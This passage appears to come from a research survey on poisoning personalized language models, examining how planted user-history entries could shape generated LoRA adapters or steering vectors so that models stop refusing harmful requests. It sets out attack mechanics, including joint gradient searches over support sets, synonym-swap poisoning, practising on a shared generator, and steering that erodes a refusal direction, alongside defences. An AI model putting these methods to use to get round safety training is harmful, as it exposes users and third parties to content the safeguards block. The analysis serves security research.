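An outsider usually controls only a small part of a history, so it matters how the generator combines the entries. When a text is too long, Doc-to-LoRA cuts it into K chunks and makes an adapter for each. It then joins them along the rank dimension, by stacking the A matrices on top of one another and placing the B matrices side by side. Multiplying the joined matrices gives

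BA = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_K A_K.

The total change to the model's weights is the sum, not the average, of the changes from the K chunks. A planted chunk therefore adds the same change to a history of 50 chunks as to a history of two.

Averaging has the opposite effect. If a system encodes 50 entries separately and takes the mean, one planted entry supplies a fiftieth of the result. Profile-to-PEFT falls in between. It retrieves only two past entries for each request, so a planted entry that gets retrieved fills one of two slots, however long the history is.

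| Design | Weight of one planted entry | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 50 separately encoded entries | 1/50 of the vector | One entry in the history |
| Profile-to-PEFT's retrieved entries | One of two slots | An entry similar to the victim's request |
| Doc-to-LoRA's joined chunks | One full update, however many chunks there are | Enough text to fill a chunk |

These weights are derived from the designs, not measured in experiments, and each is a simplification. In Profile-to-PEFT, the profile also includes a summary of the whole history, which contributed more to accuracy than the retrieved entries did. Augenstein and colleagues average over tokens, so a longer entry counts for more. Their embedder also reads all the examples as one sequence, so a planted example can alter the vectors for the tokens around it. Even without that effect, one planted example among eight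 would have a weight of about an eighth. A 2 percent change in the user vector could cause a larger or smaller change in the adapter, depending on how sensitive the rest of the generator is.

In Doc-to-LoRA's main experiments, a chunk could hold about 8,000 tokens. Many histories would each fit into a single chunk, where the Perceiver's attention would be divided between a planted post and the genuine ones.

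One experiment does show that a LoRA generator can pick up a single sentence from a long text. Charakorn and colleagues hid a sentence containing a four-digit number in filler and asked the adapted model for the number. It answered almost perfectly for texts of up to 40 chunks, or about 40,000 tokens, although the generator had trained on at most eight much shorter chunks. The researchers had trained this generator for that one question, so it had probably learned to change the model very little in response to filler. Training a generator on personal histories would not reward it in the same way for ignoring a user's genuine posts.

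Adding up the updates works poorly when every chunk contains information the model needs. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) generated adapters for separate passages, joined them as above and asked a question about each passage. Doc-to-LoRA scored 66.8 out of 100 when each question had its own passage's adapter, but 30.9 with two adapters joined, 22.9 with five and 0.6 with ten. Dividing the sum by the number of passages raised the score for ten only to 18.6. A developer who wanted to use long histories would therefore have a reason to rescale the sum, which would again dilute a planted chunk.

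In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) generate adapters for a model with 284 billion parameters, about twenty times larger than any earlier target. They join chunks in the same way and note that the update's scale doesn't shrink as chunks are added. Their generator puts what all adapters share into a separate block, which it adds only once. This should reduce the build-up from many chunks, but it leaves each chunk, including a planted one, at full strength.

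### Would the adapter inherit the model's refusals?

There is a good argument that a generator trained like Doc-to-LoRA should be about as safe as its base model, because its adapters imitate that model with the text in its prompt. If the imitation were perfect, an adapter would make the model no more likely to cause harm than the same text in a prompt would. For example, if the model would refuse to help build a weapon when a user's history was in its prompt, it would also refuse with an adapter generated from that history.

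The argument also allows for small errors. If two distributions have a KL divergence of D, computed with natural logarithms, Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in any event's probability to √(D/2). With D = 0.02, the probability of a harmful response can differ by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. So if the model complies with a harmful request 3 percent of the time with the history in its prompt, the adapted model would comply at most 13 percent of the time.

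This calculation needs the divergence over whole responses, which is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. For a response of 200 tokens, a total of 0.02 is an average of only 0.0001 per token. An average of 0.02 per token would add up to 4 nats, and the inequality would then allow a change of 141 percentage points, which is more than any probability can change. Training objectives often average over tokens, so a small training loss can be mistaken for a small divergence over the whole response. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, use such an average for CLIK, another generator that imitates its base model with the text in the prompt.

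An even bigger problem is that training controls the average divergence over ordinary texts, whereas an attacker chooses the text. Suppose that 999 texts out of 1,000 have a divergence of 0.01 and the last has a divergence of 10. The average is still only about 0.02, but the inequality offers no protection for the last text. Another problem is that Doc-to-LoRA learns from questions about the text it has just read, and few such questions are requests that a model should refuse. The objective therefore does little to constrain how the adapted model responds to a harmful request unrelated to the history.

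Charakorn and colleagues found that a generated adapter can fail to reproduce the effect of putting a text in the prompt, even when the text is harmless. They asked the usual SQuAD questions but replaced each passage with a short sentence telling the model that it was a useful assistant. The base model scored 0.201 with this sentence in its prompt, while the model with the generated adapter scored 0.096. With an unrelated book chapter, the scores were 0.175 and 0.126. They suspect that the generator had learned to expect questions about the text, and suggest adding irrelevant questions to its training. The adapted model had lost some of its ability to recall facts, which isn't the same as losing refusals.

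An adapter that faithfully imitates the base model with a history in its prompt also reproduces any weaknesses that model has. If the history contains text that would jailbreak the base model from the prompt, the adapter should jailbreak it too.

Many generators aren't trained to imitate the base model. In *SHINE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) first trained theirs to produce adapters that let the model reproduce or complete a text, then trained it on reference answers to questions. Devine and colleagues also prefer correct answers, arguing that imitation lets a weak model determine what the adapter learns. Profile-to-PEFT is trained on what users later wrote. In these systems, the model will keep its refusals only if the adapters happen not to change them.

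Augenstein and colleagues do use imitation, but the model they imitate already has an adapter trained on many people's reviews, posts or paper titles, so the generated adapters can inherit only the refusals that this model still has.

Developers may have a reason to choose imitation even if they aren't thinking about safety. When Charakorn and colleagues compared two half-trained versions of their generator, the one trained by imitation scored 0.819 on SQuAD and the one trained to predict answer tokens scored 0.763. The gap was wider on the test with the question and passage reversed.

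### How far generated adapters move the model

Even an adapter that pushes towards compliance has to overcome the base model's training. *The Override Gap* (Cheng, Shi and Li, 2026) examines what happens when a document contradicts something the model learned in pretraining. The adapted model's accuracy fell to 46.4 percent on the most deeply learned facts. Cheng and colleagues explain this by comparing margins, which measure how strongly the adapter or pretraining favours one answer over another. The adapter's margin is about the same for every document, while the pretraining margin grows with how often the model saw the fact. The generator already changes the right layers, but it doesn't change them enough to override well-known facts.

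Refusals might resist an adapter in the same way, if safety training gives them a large margin. The violence category in Pathmanathan and Huang's experiment fits this explanation, since the model kept refusing after the mask had removed the policy. But refusing is not a memorized fact, and its margin might vary widely between requests. The adapter's margin was also roughly constant across the documents that Cheng and colleagues tried, but those documents were not designed to maximize it. And if adapters are too weak to make models believe new documents, developers will be tempted to strengthen them, which could also make refusals easier to override.

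Generators already produce larger adapters than ordinary training does. Yang and colleagues compared the two on the same set of SQuAD passages, measuring size by the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

| Base model | How the adapters were made | Average size | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Doc-to-LoRA | 30.2 | 0.144 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Fine-tuning on the passage | 5.6 | 0.005 |
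| Gemma 2 2B | Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 3.5 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3 8B | SHINE | 209.4 | 0.888 |
| Qwen3 8B | Fine-tuning on the passage | 8.5 | 0.001 |
| Qwen3 8B | Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 6.1 | 0.025 |

The generated adapters are larger than fine-tuned ones and much more alike. For SHINE, a single direction accounts for 88.8 percent of the adapters' total energy (the sum of their squared sizes), compared with 2.6 percent or less for fine-tuning. A safety check calibrated on fine-tuned adapters might therefore flag every generated one as abnormal.

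Liu and colleagues deliberately designed SHINE without a bottleneck. It first condenses the text into 148 vectors per layer, which together hold at least as many numbers as the adapter, so it has no restriction like the 16 coefficients in Google's system. Surprisingly, it still used only a narrow part of the available space on ordinary passages. It is unknown how far an unusual text could push it out of that part, but without a bottleneck there may be a lot of room.

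A high cosine similarity isn't enough to dismiss Premise 2, because large adapters can be similar by this measure and still be far apart. Two adapters of size L with cosine similarity s are L√(2(1 − s)) apart. For SHINE's averages, this distance is about 99, more than ten times the size of an entire fine-tuned adapter for the same model, so the passage makes a large difference to the weights. Xie and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.998 for Profile-to-PEFT, which implies that two users' adapters typically differ by about 6 percent of their size. That difference could be trivial or substantial, depending on how large the adapters are.

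Zhong and colleagues found that the text affects only a compact portion of the weights in CLIK's adapters. If this is true of other generators, most of an adapter would be the same whatever the history contained, and an attacker could influence only the small remainder. CLIK includes an optional penalty on the size of the generated weights, but the researchers did not use it in their experiments.

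A generator can also have a fixed limit on size. The one in *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) passes its outputs through the tanh function, which keeps every entry of A and B between −1 and 1. It then multiplies BA by a fixed scale. With the published settings, which are a rank of 4, a scaling factor of 8 and a further multiplier of 0.01, no entry of the update can exceed

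4 × 8 × 0.01 / 4 = 0.08.

This limit holds for every possible input, including a crafted one, so it is a stronger guarantee than an average over training texts. But a limit of 0.08 per entry still allows a large total change across millions of entries. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with every entry at the limit would have a Frobenius norm of about 328, which is larger than the average for SHINE's entire adapter. The limit would have to be much lower to keep the generator's changes as small as those of a fine-tuned adapter, and even a small adapter can be unsafe if it changes the weights in the wrong direction.

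## Optimized example sets against learners that adapt in one pass

Even if some history would produce an unsafe adapter, an attacker still has to find it (premise 4). The evidence comes from searches against other systems that adapt in one forward pass, not against LoRA generators. The closest match is an experiment on image classifiers in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, 2022). These classifiers also get some of their parameters from a hypernetwork, but this one reads a small set of example images instead of a user's history.

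### Attacking the examples instead of the question

A few-shot classifier learns to recognize new categories from a few labelled images. These images are the support set, and the images the classifier then labels are the query set. A trained network g reads the support images x with their labels y and outputs parameters g(x, y). The classifier f uses these parameters to label a query image x*.

The ordinary way to attack a classifier is to alter one query image after the classifier has adapted. The attacker looks for a small change δ that maximizes

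Loss( f(x* + δ, g(x, y)), y* ),

where y* is the correct label and the loss is high when the classifier gets it wrong. This spoils the answer for one image. In adversarial support poisoning, the attacker alters the support images and maximizes

Loss( f(x*, g(x + δ, y)), y* ),

with no pixel changing by more than a limit ε. The change is now inside g, so it affects the parameters and through them every later prediction. The attacker therefore computes the loss over a whole query set, and alters many support images together so that their effects add up.

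The search works like this:

1. Add a little random noise to the support images that the attacker controls.
2. Generate the parameters from the support set, label the query images and compute the loss.
3. Trace the loss back through the classifier and through g, to find out whether each pixel should get brighter or darker to make the loss larger.
4. Move every pixel one small step in that direction, then undo any part of the change that exceeds ε.
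5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, which Oldewage and colleagues did 100 times in their main experiment.

The main target was Simple CNAPs. Its generated parameters rescale and shift the signals inside a shared image-recognition network, somewhat as an adapter modifies a shared language model. The tests used Meta-Dataset, a collection of image datasets, with support sets of up to 500 images. The attacker altered 20 percent of the images in each class by at most 5 percent of the brightness range (ε = 0.05).

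For comparison, Oldewage and colleagues tried a "swap" attack that takes less computation. They altered images in the ordinary way, one at a time against a classifier that had already adapted, then put them into the support set. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | No attack | Swap attack | Joint attack, new query images | Joint attack, query images used in the search |
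|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 78.5 | 65.3 | 7.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 53.5 | 25.0 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet | 52.2 | 42.8 | 14.8 | 1.5 |
| Quick Draw (sketches) | 74.1 | 57.7 | 41.3 | 32.8 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 90.3 | 85.8 | 68.9 | 58.8 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 65.3 | 51.2 | 21.3 | 11.7 |

An attacker who can see the weights can find a set of examples that ruins the generated parameters, and the damage extends to images not used in the search. Premise 4 therefore holds for this system under white-box conditions.

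### The attack on a different network

Most attackers can't see the weights of the system they want to attack, but they can run the search on a similar model, called a surrogate, and hope that the result transfers. Oldewage and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100 with a target that differed only very slightly from the surrogate. The target was also a Simple CNAPs model, and its image-recognition network had trained on the same data under similar conditions, but it didn't use the generated rescaling parameters. The researchers also allowed much larger changes to the images than before.

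| Altered images | Surrogate, joint attack | Target, no attack | Target, joint attack | Target, swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, ε = 1.0 | 3.6 | 38.6 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| All, ε = 0.3 | 3.2 | 39.1 | 10.2 | 9.0 |
| Half, ε = 0.3 | 3.6 | 40.1 | 28.9 | 29.9 |

Both attacks transferred well when the attacker altered every image. With fewer images altered, the joint attack transferred poorly because its search had found weaknesses specific to the surrogate network. With half the images altered, it lowered accuracy by 51 points on the surrogate but only 11 on the target, no better than the swap attack. In a later test with a fifth of the images altered, it lowered the target's accuracy only from 55.1 to 51.7 percent, slightly less than the swap attack did.

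One of two explanations Oldewage and colleagues considered was that the two models draw the boundaries between categories in different places. To correct for this, they relabelled the surrogate's support images with the target's predictions before searching. The target's accuracy under attack then fell to 19.2 percent, compared with 28.9 percent without relabelling, but the swap attack improved almost as much, lowering accuracy to 21.4 percent. Relabelling was the only remedy that helped substantially, and it requires the attacker to query the target.

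The other explanation was that the search overfits to the surrogate or to the particular support set. They tried starting from images that already fooled the classifier, varying the unaltered images during the search, and randomly switching off some of the generated parameters. None of these changes made the joint attack reliably better than the swap attack. They also pointed out that Simple CNAPs encodes the support set as a whole, so the effect of an altered image depends on the unaltered ones around it. They concluded that poor transfer prevents the attack from being used in practice.

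Backdoor attacks also succeed less often when moved to a different model. *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?* (2024) reports an attack through the support set that succeeded 99.2 percent of the time when the attacker had the victim's pretrained model. The success rate fell to a little over 40 percent on a different model, even after the researchers optimized the images against several models at once.

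Poisoned support sets may also be easy to spot. In *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers*, Tan, Chong and colleagues (2021) attacked all five support images of one class and found that the altered images were unusually similar to each other. Given four of them, one classifier recognized the fifth as the same class nearly 100 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for clean images. Their detector holds out one image, filters fine detail out of the other four, and measures how much the classifier's output for the held-out image changes.

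In one test, the detector ranked a poisoned set above a clean one 99.9 percent of the time. It did worse when the attacker had altered only one of the five images, though that attack also did less damage. The attacks weren't designed to evade the detector, so these figures are probably optimistic. Researchers still took the threat seriously in later work. The guarantees in *FCert* (2024), for example, are meant to hold against an attacker who knows the model's parameters and the whole support set.

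### Attacks on inferred parameters

Amortized Bayesian inference resembles a LoRA generator in another way, because the network's output describes the parameters of a second model. Scientists often have a simulator, such as a model of a few neurons, and want to know which parameter values could have produced a recording. They train a network on simulated recordings, and the trained network converts a real recording x in a single pass into a probability distribution q(θ | x) over the parameters θ.

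Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, looked for the small change to a recording that maximizes

KL( q(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x + δ) ).

On all six main benchmark tasks, attacks on 10,000 observations per task moved the distribution several orders of magnitude further than random noise of the same size. The attack also worked on a network that infers 31 parameters of a nerve circuit in a crab. Simulations with the parameters inferred under attack no longer matched the recording, so the network had made an error rather than responded correctly to new data.

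As with the image classifiers, the attacks were specific to the network. Different networks trained on the same task had largely different weaknesses.

Gloeckler and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty during training. For a small change δ to the input, the divergence above is approximately ½ δᵀIδ, where the matrix I (the Fisher information) measures how quickly the output changes in each direction of the input. Penalizing the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries made the network much more robust but slightly less accurate. Training took four times as long, and the network's estimates became more cautious. A 2025 review, *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, treats such attacks as the worst case of a more general problem, which is that these networks can fail on data unlike their training data.

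Some networks of this kind are much harder to attack. The one in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (2022) resisted small changes unusually well, partly because its first layer starts from the patterns found in clean signals, which removes most of what an attacker adds. A summarizer that passes on only common tendencies might protect a LoRA generator in a similar way.

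### Poisoned examples in a prompt

A language model can also learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. The model adapts in one pass without generating an adapter, and the examples can be text.

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, studied attackers who want one particular answer, not just a wrong one. Their models learned linear functions from 40 examples, each with 20 input numbers and one output. In the simplest model, a single altered example can force any answer. That model roughly takes one step of gradient descent, so in simplified form its prediction is

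(1/40) × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_query).

Suppose a planted example has xᵢ · x_query = 10 and a fortieth of the weight. It adds 10y/40 = y/4 to the prediction, so an attacker can raise the prediction by 5 by setting y to 20. Because the attacker can make y as large as they like, averaging is weak protection unless something limits the size of each entry. A LoRA generator could have such a limit if its encoder scaled every entry's vector to the same length.

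Larger models in the style of GPT-2 were also vulnerable. Changing the inputs of one example was enough to bring the model's output very close to the attacker's chosen answer, while changing only the outputs usually took several examples. Longer prompts helped when the number of altered examples was fixed, but not when their share of the prompt was fixed.

Anwar and colleagues found that adding layers did not consistently improve robustness. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) proves that deeper models are more robust, but for a different task and a simplified model. The transfer results match those for images. Attacks transferred well between small models but poorly between larger ones that differed only in the random seed used in training.

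Searches also work on real text. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, changed at most five words, characters or tokens in each example and left the label unchanged. Their method looks for changes that push the model's internal activations far from their original values at every layer. It deletes each word in turn to find the most influential ones, then tries synonyms for those one at a time and keeps whichever shifts the activations most.

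With synonyms in every example, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on movie-review sentiment fell from 88.6 to 18.5 percent. Guessing between the two labels would score about 50 percent, so the model must often have chosen the wrong label or given neither.

The same altered examples, made with Llama-2-7B, lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 95.1 to 81.5 percent. Text attacks can evidently transfer to a black-box model, though they lose much of their strength. Llama's accuracy fell by a little over 7 percent when a tenth of the pool of examples was altered, and by 15 percent when a fifth was. All of these models are old, and the numbers may not hold for current ones.

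An attacker who only wants to control how a model treats certain inputs may need to know very little about the model. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested two models that classify network traffic after reading 2,000 labelled rows. Without using gradients, they added the same artificial pattern to ten of the rows and labelled them harmless. On one dataset, one model then accepted 96 percent of malicious traffic that carried the pattern, and the other accepted nearly 100 percent. Accuracy on ordinary traffic barely changed, even with far more poisoned rows.

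Nassiri and colleagues also tested an attacker who could choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows the model saw but could not alter them. Filling up to 20 percent of the context with rows close to the boundary between the classes had no systematic effect. They tested only this selection method, and a better one might work, but the result suggests that choosing which true records enter a history helps an attacker much less than writing false ones.

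### From image sets to user histories

#### Text is harder to search

An attacker can change a pixel slightly in the best direction given by the gradient, but can only replace a word with another word. An entry of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000 allow 3.2 million single-token changes. Profile-to-PEFT takes 0.57 seconds to produce an adapter, so trying every change would take about three weeks, not counting the time to test the resulting models. Trying 20 synonyms for each of five words would take 100 tries per round, or about a minute.

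An attacker with the weights can also use gradients to choose which replacements to try. This should be fairly easy against generators that read the text directly, such as Doc-to-LoRA or the one for phones. Profile-to-PEFT's written summary is an obstacle because gradients don't normally pass through written text, so the attacker would rely more on trial and error.

Image attackers have to keep their changes nearly invisible, but a user who attacks their own variant of the model can submit whatever the service accepts, including entries that no person would plausibly write. An outsider has less freedom because the entries may have to look normal to the victim or to a filter.

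#### The summarizer and the retriever

He and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase the poisoned examples before giving them to Llama-2-7B, which is close to testing a summarizer. These are average accuracies, in percent, over their five tasks.

| Type of change | Original text | After paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 71.6 |
| Synonyms | 16.1 | 40.4 |
| Characters | 21.9 | 50.0 |
| Extra tokens at the end | 15.2 | 65.0 |

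Paraphrasing removed most of the damage from added tokens, which are often meaningless strings, but left much of the damage from synonyms. A summary compresses text far more than a paraphrase does, so it would probably remove even more of these small changes. An attack that works through the meaning of the entries would have a better chance, since a planted theme could survive as a sentence in the summary.

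Profile-to-PEFT doesn't summarize the entries it retrieves, but an attacker who relies on them has to write an entry that both matches the victim's request and pushes the adapter in the direction the attacker wants, and these aims may conflict. A user who attacks their own variant avoids this problem because they choose both the entry and the request.

#### Practising on the same generator

The failure to transfer seems to help protect a company that keeps its weights secret. Even if the company used Profile-to-PEFT's public code, its own training run would produce a different generator. The experiments on image classifiers and in-context learners suggest that examples optimized on a surrogate would be much less effective against it.

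However, every user of the service shares the same generator. An outsider could open an account, test entries there and plant the ones that work in a victim's history. The weights would be identical, so the attacker would need no surrogate. The rest of the victim's history would differ, but the image results suggest this may not stop the attack. When Tan, Chong and colleagues optimized the five images of one class while varying the images of all the others, the attack kept working on new combinations. But their attacker controlled every example of the target class, whereas an outsider may control only a handful of entries among thousands.

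Practising also takes many tries. An attacker who tested 100 candidate histories with 50 harmful requests each would send 5,000 harmful requests, which a company could easily notice. If the service updates adapters once a day, the search would take 100 days on one account, although the attacker could use several. An outsider who wants to promote a product could test candidates with innocent shopping questions, which would attract much less attention.

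#### A specific behaviour instead of an error

Oldewage and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, so many different errors qualified. A badly distorted adapter might stop a language model from refusing, but it might also stop the model from writing coherent answers. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs a variant that complies and is still competent, so the search has to optimize for both.

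The experiments on regression and network traffic show that attackers can get a specific output from a learner that adapts in one pass. But that output was a number or a label that the model could always produce, while a LoRA generator may be unable to produce a variant that is both compliant and competent. Anwar and colleagues note that targeted attacks also tend to transfer worse than attacks meant only to cause errors.

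An outsider who wants biased recommendations has an easier job and may not need an optimized history. Personalization systems learn to pick up preferences from a history, so the generator is already good at adapting to a few entries that praise a product.

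## Steering vectors and strengths set from user history

Steering adds a vector, multiplied by a strength, to a model's activations, and a user's history can determine the vector, the strength or both. Premises 2 and 3 are easier to examine for steering than for adapters, because the intervention is a short list of numbers added at a known layer, and its immediate effect on refusal is simple to calculate.

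### From a history to an intervention

*Fints* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes its vectors from the questions in a user's past records. For each question, it runs the base model once with related records from the same user and once with records picked at random from other users, then subtracts the second set of activations from the first. The difference should reflect what is particular to this user. Fints takes this difference at two points inside one layer, after the attention mechanism and after the MLP, and stores both vectors with a numerical code for the text that produced them.

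When a new request arrives, Fints finds the stored vectors whose codes are most similar to the request. It averages these vectors, usually with more weight on the closer matches, and adds the result at the same two points. The developer chooses the strengths beforehand, using validation data, so the user's history determines only the vectors.

Fints works well even with short histories. When users had about six records each, it scored 0.392 on ROUGE-1 for writing abstracts, compared with 0.376 for OPPU, which trains an adapter for every user. With the full histories, Fints scored 0.399 and OPPU scored 0.385. Working well with short histories is useful for new users, but it also means a few records can determine the vector.

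A later paper, *Fleet Pilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026), keeps the past question and the user's recorded answer identical in the two runs and changes only the surrounding records. FleetPilot also puts retrieved records in the prompt, so a planted record could affect the model through both the prompt and the steering. Setting the steering strengths to zero leaves the prompt unchanged, which would make it easy to measure how much of an attack's effect came from the steering.

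Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, use user data to set both the directions and the strengths of steering vectors. Their assistant runs on a phone and offers help without being asked. After each suggestion, the user can accept, reject or ignore it, rate it in five categories such as timing and communication style, and write a comment. If the user rejects or ignores the suggestion, or gives a rating below 3 out of 5, the system uses the assistant's reply as an example of what to avoid and the comment as an example of what to aim for.

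The assistant keeps a running average of the activations for each of the two kinds of example, separately for each user and category. The steering direction is the difference between the two averages. Repeated complaints increase the steering strength up to a fixed limit, and the strength decays when no recent feedback supports it. In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, this steering improved the rated quality of interactions about as much as fine-tuning on each user's preferences.

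*HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) is more like a LoRA generator, because it trains a hypernetwork to generate the steering vector. The hypernetwork takes a short description of the desired behaviour, such as an instruction to answer in the syntax of a programming language. The best version also takes the base model's activations for the current request. Training used about 16,000 descriptions and a loss that rewards the steered model for producing the expected text.

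HyperSteer scored 0.934 out of 2 with a 9-billion-parameter model on descriptions it had never seen, compared with 1.091 for putting the instruction in the prompt. The score combines how well the model follows the request, how well it follows the description and how fluently it writes. Sun and colleagues didn't give the hypernetwork user histories, but a company could use a profile as the description.

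The user's data determines even less in *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which computes fixed vectors for personality traits such as "outgoing" and "careless". Before each reply, the base model reads a personal description and the latest message, then predicts a strength between −2 and +2 for each of five personality dimensions. The system ignores strengths from −0.5 to +0.5 and adds up the remaining vectors, scaled by their strengths. In the experiments, the description is of a character the model plays, such as a food truck owner, but a user profile could replace it.

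Premise 2 is true of all these systems in the sense that different inputs lead to different interventions, but how far a small change in a history moves the vector depends on how each system combines the records.

### What an attacker would have to write

Fints selects a planted record's vectors only if the record resembles the victim's later requests. Suppose it selects five records, and the planted one has a similarity of 0.8 to the request while the other four have 0.6 each. The planted record then gets 0.8/3.2, or 25 percent, of the weight, only slightly more than the 20 percent it would get from an equal split. But Fints doesn't scale the vectors to the same length, so a record that causes an unusually large difference in activations has more influence than its weight alone would give it.

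One planted record can also alter the vectors of several genuine records, because Fints uses the user's records as context when it computes vectors for other past questions.

An attacker might not need access to the victim's account. Fints subtracts activations it gets from other users' records, which could include the attacker's. Because Fints picks these records at random, the attacker would need many accounts to have much effect. A company could prevent this by using a fixed set of vetted records instead.

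The subtraction method also makes the search in premise 4 easier, because it has no trained generator that a company could keep secret. If the base model is public, an attacker can run it at home and calculate the vectors that a candidate record would produce, except for the effects of the victim's other records and the random comparison. Training also hasn't restricted these vectors to a limited family, as it has in Google's system for phones, which uses weighted sums of 16 matrices.

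Someone attacking the 1,000 Personas assistant would have to submit feedback instead of posts. Users can easily do this to change their own variant, by rejecting a suggestion and writing any comment they like. The published method sorts comments into categories, but it has no step to stop a comment about communication style from moving the model in some other direction. An outsider would have to give feedback as the victim, on the victim's device, which is much harder than getting a post into a feed.

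Removing bad feedback later could be difficult. The assistant stores running averages instead of past interactions, so a service that later identified a malicious comment would have no record of how much that comment contributed. The decay reduces the strength over time, but the comment stays in the average that sets the direction.

With HyperSteer, the attacker has to change the description. If a model writes the description by summarizing the user's history, the attack has to survive the summary, as it must with Profile-to-PEFT. The results on unseen descriptions suggest that the attacker wouldn't be limited to behaviours from the training set. Sun and colleagues warn that bad actors could use steering to get around a model's safety mechanisms.

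One system filters the history before computing a vector. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, wanted to remove text that says little about the user, such as stock phrases. SteerX calculates how much the user's other records, H⁻, raise the probability of each token t in a record:

Δ = log p(t | H⁻, C) − log p(t | C),

where C is the task. It keeps the tokens for which Δ passes a threshold, which was 1.0 for product reviews. With natural logarithms, that means the other records must make the token at least 2.7 times as likely. A token whose probability rises from 1 to 3 percent stays, and one that rises from 1 to 2 percent goes. A language model then turns the remaining tokens into a description of the user's style, and the system steers with that.

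This would probably remove much of a single planted record unrelated to the rest of the history. Several planted records on the same theme would make each other's words more likely, so they could all get through. The experiments used only two retrieved records per request, so a matching pair could fill both places. One version of SteerX also mixes the original text back in. For reviews, it gave the unfiltered record 40 percent of the weight in the vector and the description 60 percent.

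| System | What the user's data sets | What an attacker would have to write |
|---|---|---|
| Fints | The vectors | Records similar to the victim's later requests |
| FleetPilot | The vectors and part of the prompt | Records similar to the victim's later requests |
| SteerX | A filtered style description, then the steering | Several records that support each other |
| 1,000 Personas assistant | A direction and a strength in five categories | Rejections, low ratings and comments |
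| HyperSteer, if given a profile | The whole vector | Text that changes the profile |
| PERSONA, if given a profile | Five strengths for fixed vectors | Text that changes the predicted traits |

### How an innocent direction can weaken refusal

Researchers can find a refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. The more an activation points along this direction, the more likely the model is to refuse. A steering vector for an unrelated trait can point partly the opposite way, so adding it reduces the signal that triggers refusal.

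Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, describe this with a simple model in which refusal depends on whether a score passes a threshold. Suppose that the model refuses when its activations have a component of at least 3 along the refusal direction, and that a harmful request produces a component of 4. The system adds a vector of length 1 whose cosine similarity with the refusal direction is −0.2, at strength 6. The component falls to

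4 + 6 × (−0.2) = 2.8,

and the model complies. At strength 4, the component would have been 3.2 and the model would still have refused.

The vector in this example looks harmless because nearly all of it is unrelated to refusal, with the part at right angles to the refusal direction having a length of 0.98. But an overlap of 0.2 is much larger than chance would produce. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude. At that overlap, the strength would need to exceed 60 to bring the component along the refusal direction below 3.

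Real models don't have such a sharp threshold, and their later layers can amplify or undo the change. Xiong and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which steering in random directions made models less safe, so overlap with one refusal direction can't be the only cause.

### How much steering changes attack success

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, openness and a tendency to hallucinate, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. The harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100. They sent each request plainly and with two simple jailbreaks. One, called prefix injection, tells the model to begin its answer with a sentence of agreement, and the other forbids the usual refusal phrases.

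Across many combinations of model, behaviour and attack, steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 percentage points and lowered it by as much as 50. The paper reports these changes as percentages, but it defines them as one rate minus the other. For plain requests, the change was usually less than 15 points, so most of the damage came from combining steering with a jailbreak.

As one might expect, steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made the models easier to jailbreak. But steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them safer, and so did steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights, which also made a model refuse more harmless requests. A vector's label is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe. A planted history could also make a victim's assistant refuse ordinary requests, which would inconvenience the victim but not endanger others.

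The steered models mostly stayed competent. In the conditions tested, steering changed the accuracy of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by at most 3.2 points. That makes steering more worrying than an attack that stops a model from refusing by damaging its general abilities.

Li and colleagues then checked whether overlap with the refusal direction explained the results. For each model, they measured each vector's overlap and compared it with the vector's effect on attack success, then removed the overlapping part and tested again. These are the figures for prefix injection.

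| Model | Variation in effect explained by overlap | Average change, original vectors | Average change, overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2% | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Llama 2 7B | 87% | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Gemma 7B | 87% | 5.6 points | 4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85% | 13.5 points | 11.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91% | 20.6 points | 17.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88% | 12.7 points | 10.2 points |

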